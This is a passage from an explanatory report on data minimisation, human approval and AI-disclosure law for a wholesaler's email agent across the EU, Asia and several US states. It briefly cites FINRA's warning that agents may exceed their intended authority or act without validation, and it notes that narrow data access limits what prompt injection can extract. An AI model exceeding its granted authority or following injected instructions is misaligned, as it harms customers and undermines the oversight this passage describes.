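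| Task | Data it needs | Data to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a parcel enquiry | The message, the order, the carrier's tracking data | Payment history, staff notes |
| Merge duplicate records | Names, addresses, customer numbers | Correspondence |
| Send a payment reminder | Balance, invoices, messages about payment | Other correspondence, staff notes on other subjects |
| Recommend whether to keep a credit account open | Payment history, instalment agreements, confirmed disputes | Health and family matters, unconfirmed notes |

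Some new uses of data are compatible with the old one. The wholesaler recorded the café owner's payments to manage what she owes, so using them to review her credit is close to that purpose. Using her oven complaint in the credit review is much harder to justify, because she wrote it to get an oven repaired.

Email is particularly difficult because people include all kinds of personal information in it. If the owner explains that she paid late because she was in hospital, she has given the wholesaler health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Article 22 forbids automated decisions based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law provides for it in the substantial public interest. An agent that adds "in hospital, short of cash" to the customer record and retrieves the note during a credit review could break this rule without anyone intending it. The ICO lists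 the unintended use of such data among the new risks of agents.

An instruction to ignore irrelevant data is as weak as an instruction not to send certain emails. Having ordinary software fetch the data is more reliable. When a message arrives, the software identifies the customer, retrieves the few records the task requires and passes only these to the model, which has no tool for searching the rest. The step that sorts incoming mail has to read each message in full, but it can pass on "asks for instalments" and leave out the mention of a hospital. Narrow access also limits the damage from prompt injection, since an attacker can't make the agent reveal data it can't read.

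Minimisation can leave an agent with too little data. If the invoice job has no access to last week's agreement to pay in instalments, it will send a reminder it shouldn't, and the data were then not "adequate" for the task. To find out how much data the agent needs, the wholesaler could run 300 old parcel enquiries with and without the payment history. If no reply changes in substance, the history probably matters in fewer than 1% of cases, and the agent can do without it. The test also uses personal data, so the wholesaler should first remove names and addresses where it can.

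The same trade-off applies to approvers, who catch more errors when they see more of the background. This is a reason to show the accounts employee the invoices and the complaint behind a disputed note, but it doesn't justify giving everyone who approves mail access to the customer's entire correspondence. For example, an approver who releases order confirmations does not need to know that a café owner has been in hospital.

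## Disclosure and oversight rules in Asia and the United States

If the wholesaler starts selling to customers in Asia and the United States, its autonomy levels, gate and AI labels will be subject to several kinds of rules. Some regulate agents themselves, some regulate messages that could be mistaken for a person's, and others regulate decisions about people.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's framework for AI agents is the closest match to the wholesaler's design. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched it on 22 January 2026. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*), but companies remain legally accountable for what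 their agents do.

Like Feng and colleagues, IMDA distinguishes an agent's powers from its autonomy. It cites their scale and sets out four levels of human involvement:

- The agent proposes, and a person reviews and approves every action.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval at significant steps.
- The agent works alone and needs approval only at critical steps or failures.
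- The agent works without approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

IMDA does not prescribe a level for each kind of task. A company has to weigh how bad and how likely an error would be, considering factors such as access to sensitive data, the complexity of the task and whether anyone can undo the action. IMDA gives sending email to outsiders as an example of an action that is hard to undo.

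One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can do this. Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests on its own, such as password resets, and someone audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licences but gives no error rates, so it is evidence that the sorting is workable, but not that it is safe. The criterion of realistic review is still a useful addition to the wholesaler's criteria, since a person couldn't realistically review each step of a live chat.

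IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software to instructions in a prompt. It also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and that employees not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. For example, a salesperson who may grant discounts of up to 5% could not have an agent grant 10%.

IMDA recommends human approval before significant actions, and its examples of irreversible ones include "sending communications" and making payments. Applied strictly, this would stop the wholesaler from sending first reminders for amounts under €500 without human approval. But these are only examples, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. The wholesaler can reasonably argue that an accurate reminder for a small amount has low stakes, provided it has checked a sample. IMDA also suggests requiring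 approval for unusual behaviour. If the agent normally prepares 30 reminders a day and one morning prepares 300, the system should hold them all for approval, even if each is for less than €500.

The framework advises companies to keep approval requests short and avoid long logs. But the shortest screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment led to unsafe approvals most often. A short request works only if it includes the facts that could reveal an error.

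To check that approvers stay effective, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. A low rejection rate may just mean that few messages are faulty, so these figures can't replace testing approvers with planted errors. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if the approver can't be reached.

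**Informing users.** IMDA says companies should tell people at the point of interaction, and not only in separate documentation, that they are dealing with an agent. Companies should also explain what the agent may do and decide, how it uses people's data, and which human contact is responsible if something goes wrong. For the wholesaler, the contact is the most useful of these because a customer can call that person to dispute an invoice.

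The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, gave similar but much shorter advice in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned that agents may act without human validation, exceed their intended authority and take steps that are hard to trace. It asked firms to consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track an agent's actions and how to restrict them. The report created no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and customer communications apply whatever technology a firm uses. Those rules do not bind a seller of catering equipment. A broker with the same design could use the gate's records as evidence of supervision, but would still have to meet the rules in full.

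### Labelling in South Korea and China

South Korea's binding rules, the AI Basic Act and its accompanying decree, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the rules can also apply to companies outside the country.

According to the law firm Shin & Kim, Article 31 requires a business offering a product or service that uses generative AI to tell users so in advance and to label the output as AI-generated. Both duties matter for business mail. A third duty covers realistic audio, images and video, which a text reminder does not contain.

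The advance notice can appear in the general terms of use or a contract. A company that relied on the same notice in the EU could be in breach, because the European Commission does not accept terms and conditions alone as disclosure.

The wholesaler may not have these duties. They fall on businesses that provide AI products or services, and the act excludes those who merely receive them, as Shin & Kim point out. The wholesaler receives a service from the company that rents it the model, but it also runs an agent that its own customers deal with. It could argue that it sells fryers, not AI. A firm that bought a finished agent would have a better case for being a mere user. Since the wholesaler already labels its mail for the EU, labelling its Korean mail too is easier than relying on this argument.

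The act also requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI. *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (Ynetnews, 2026) gives healthcare and nuclear safety as examples. An ordinary payment reminder falls well outside this category.

China's measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Like the EU, China combines visible and hidden labels. Text needs a visible label at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between, and files need metadata that identify the content as AI-generated and name the provider. The measures apply to online services already covered by China's rules on algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The generative AI rules exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A customer-service chat on a public Chinese website is therefore more likely to be covered than a reminder to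 one existing customer, though it is unclear whether the reminder is covered.

### Bot disclosure in California, Utah and Maine

Three US states require companies to disclose bots in commerce, but each duty has a different trigger. California's depends on the sender's intent, Utah's mainly on the customer's question and Maine's on the impression the message gives.

**California.** Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the user intends to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot removes liability under this section.

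An accurate payment reminder almost certainly falls outside this law, because it deceives nobody about its content and concerns a sale that has already happened. The law would be more relevant if the agent appeared in the web shop as "Sophie" and falsely told a restaurant that only two fryers were left. It would not matter that the restaurant is a company, because the law's definition of a person, which CalMatters reproduces, includes corporations. The same text limits "online" to public-facing websites and applications, so private email may not qualify.

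LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are wholly or substantially not a person's. An account on which employees write half of the messages may therefore not be a bot. It is less clear whether an employee's approval of an agent's message makes it the employee's action.

A bill to amend the law passed the state Assembly 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee held it back that August (LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025)). Companies with customers in California should also check AB 1609, which became law on 28 September 2026 and adds a new chapter on AI to the same code (GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026)).

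Utah's AI law, as amended in 2025, requires a business using generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose this when the customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. People in certain licensed occupations must disclose it without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving sensitive data and significant personal advice. A business that discloses clearly at the start of the interaction and throughout it is protected from enforcement of these duties. The duty to disclose when asked gives little protection to people who never ask directly, and most participants in AISI's *RealityTest* did not ask directly.

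**Maine.** The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) cover chatbots and "any other computer technology" used in trade with a consumer. If a reasonable consumer could be misled into believing they are dealing with a human, the business must clearly tell them they are not. The sender's intent is irrelevant, and a breach counts as an unfair trade practice. The law firm Verrill (2025) expects many companies to disclose in every case so that they don't have to judge when a consumer could be misled. That makes sense for email, which usually gives no sign of whether a human wrote it.

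State disclosure rules have different triggers. For example, a customer might reply to an unlabelled AI message with "Thanks, and enjoy your holiday!" In Maine, the reply is some evidence that the message was misleading. In Utah, the ordinary duty to disclose does not apply because the customer hasn't asked a question. In California, the customer's mistake does not trigger the duty unless there was an intent to deceive.

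Most of the wholesaler's customers are businesses. Utah's ordinary duty and Maine's law protect consumers, so they probably do not cover a hotel company. It is less certain whether they cover a sole trader.

### Decisions about people in Colorado and California

Colorado addresses cases that bot laws do not, such as an agent closing a café owner's credit account. Many summaries describe the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect. On 14 May 2026, the governor signed a replacement that applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, although a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

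The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone, such as one about a job or financial service. To count as a material influence, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A payment reminder is not a consequential decision. The act also excludes customer-service triage, the communication of decisions and other routine processes that do not influence access to a covered service.

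Closing a credit account is different because the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, defines a financial or lending service to include extending credit and offering instalment plans. The wording has no exception for suppliers, so giving a customer 30 days to pay could well count. The EU's draft classification guidelines leave this point unclear. The act's definition of a consumer is also broad enough that a sole trader probably qualifies.

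For a café owner in Denver, the wholesaler would then have these duties:

1. Before the decision, it gives a clear notice that it uses such technology. A prominent public notice near the point of interaction is enough.
2. Within 30 days of closing the account, it explains the decision, the system's role and the owner's rights.
3. On request, it tells her how to correct wrong data and gives her a chance to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

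The August draft would require more detail in the explanation. Citing internal policies would not be enough, and the wholesaler would have to disclose any risk score the agent used.

Colorado defines meaningful human review more precisely than the EU does. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of input and main factors. For the misfiled oven complaint, the primary evidence is the invoices and the complaint itself, not the agent's note. An approver who sees only the closing email could not meet this standard. But the review can come after the decision has taken effect, as it can under the UK's rules.

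#### When approval takes a decision outside the rules

California's own rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with yearly revenue above about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The wholesaler's €40 million turnover would put it above that limit if it did business there.

California's rules apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If an accounts employee just clicks "approve" before an account is closed, the rules still apply.

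Colorado has no such general exclusion, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. If the agent recommends closure and the recommendation affects the result, the act can apply even after a careful review. A company might still argue that the output had no material influence if the reviewer examined every case and its inputs and reached an independent judgement. As with the SCHUFA judgment, comparing decisions made with and without seeing the recommendation could help test that argument. For a company with customers in both states, the easiest approach is to apply California's standard to the approver and give Colorado's notices regardless of who approved the decision.

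Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties. Companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, but may not if it was knowing or repeated. The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. The Chamber also wanted companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are issued. Until then, it is safer to base a design on the statute than on the draft rules.

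Colorado has also passed a Chatbot Safety Act, which from the same date will require operators of conversational AI services to tell users they are dealing with AI. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists the act's other duties, including estimating users' ages and responding to signs of self-harm. These duties suit public chatbots much better than an agent that sends reminders, but a company with a public chat should check whether the act covers its service.

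### The rules compared

None of the binding rules in this table sets duties according to an agent's autonomy level. A company can use levels to organise its controls, but a regulator cannot tell from a level such as "L3" whether the company has complied.

| Rule | What triggers disclosure | Human review | Refers to levels of autonomy? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | People interact with an agent | Recommended at significant steps | Yes, four levels of human involvement | Voluntary |
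| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A business offers a service using generative or high-impact AI | Oversight required for high-impact AI | No | Binding |
| China's labelling measures | A covered online service generates content | None | No | Binding |
| California's bot law | Intent to deceive in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote | None | Only indirectly, in defining a bot | Binding |
| Utah's AI law | A consumer clearly asks; certain high-risk professional services | None | No | Binding |
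| Maine's chatbot law | A reasonable consumer could be misled | None | No | Binding |
| Colorado's decision law | Technology materially influences a consequential decision | On request after an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | No, but it asks how far the output affects the decision | Binding from 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| California's decision rules | Technology replaces human decision-making in a significant decision | An appeal to a person can replace the right to opt out | Only indirectly, through the test of human involvement | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
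| FINRA's 2025 report | No separate trigger for agents | Firms should consider where to require it | No fixed levels | Guidance; existing rules bind brokers |

### One payment reminder under four regimes

The agent automatically sends a sole trader a reminder for €300. The reminder opens with the line "An AI agent wrote and sent this message on behalf of [company name]", followed by the telephone number of someone in accounts.

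| Where the customer is | Is disclosure required? | Is the label enough? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes for disclosure, but the text also needs a machine-readable mark |
| Singapore | Recommended | Mostly; the company should also explain what the agent may do and how it uses data |
| South Korea | Probably safest to assume so | Yes for the output, but users also need notice in advance |
| Maine | Yes, if the sole trader counts as a consumer | Very likely |

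One visible label can therefore serve all four places, but the additional duties need separate measures. The wholesaler can add the machine-readable mark to every email, give Korean customers advance notice in their contracts, and link to a short page about the agent's powers and use of data.

The rules could differ if an employee reviews the reminder and sends it from their own account as the customer's main contact. The EU then no longer requires disclosure, though it still requires the mark. In Maine, the customer is dealing with a human being. But South Korea's labelling duty depends on whether generative AI produced the output, and Shin & Kim's summary mentions no exception for human review. A company that removes labels after review should check Korean law first, or keep the label on everything the agent drafts.

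Labelling the email as written by an AI agent also does not justify a decision that the email announces. If the reminder tells a café owner in Colorado in January 2027 that the agent has closed her credit account, she may be entitled to an explanation, a way to correct the data and a human review, none of which the label provides.
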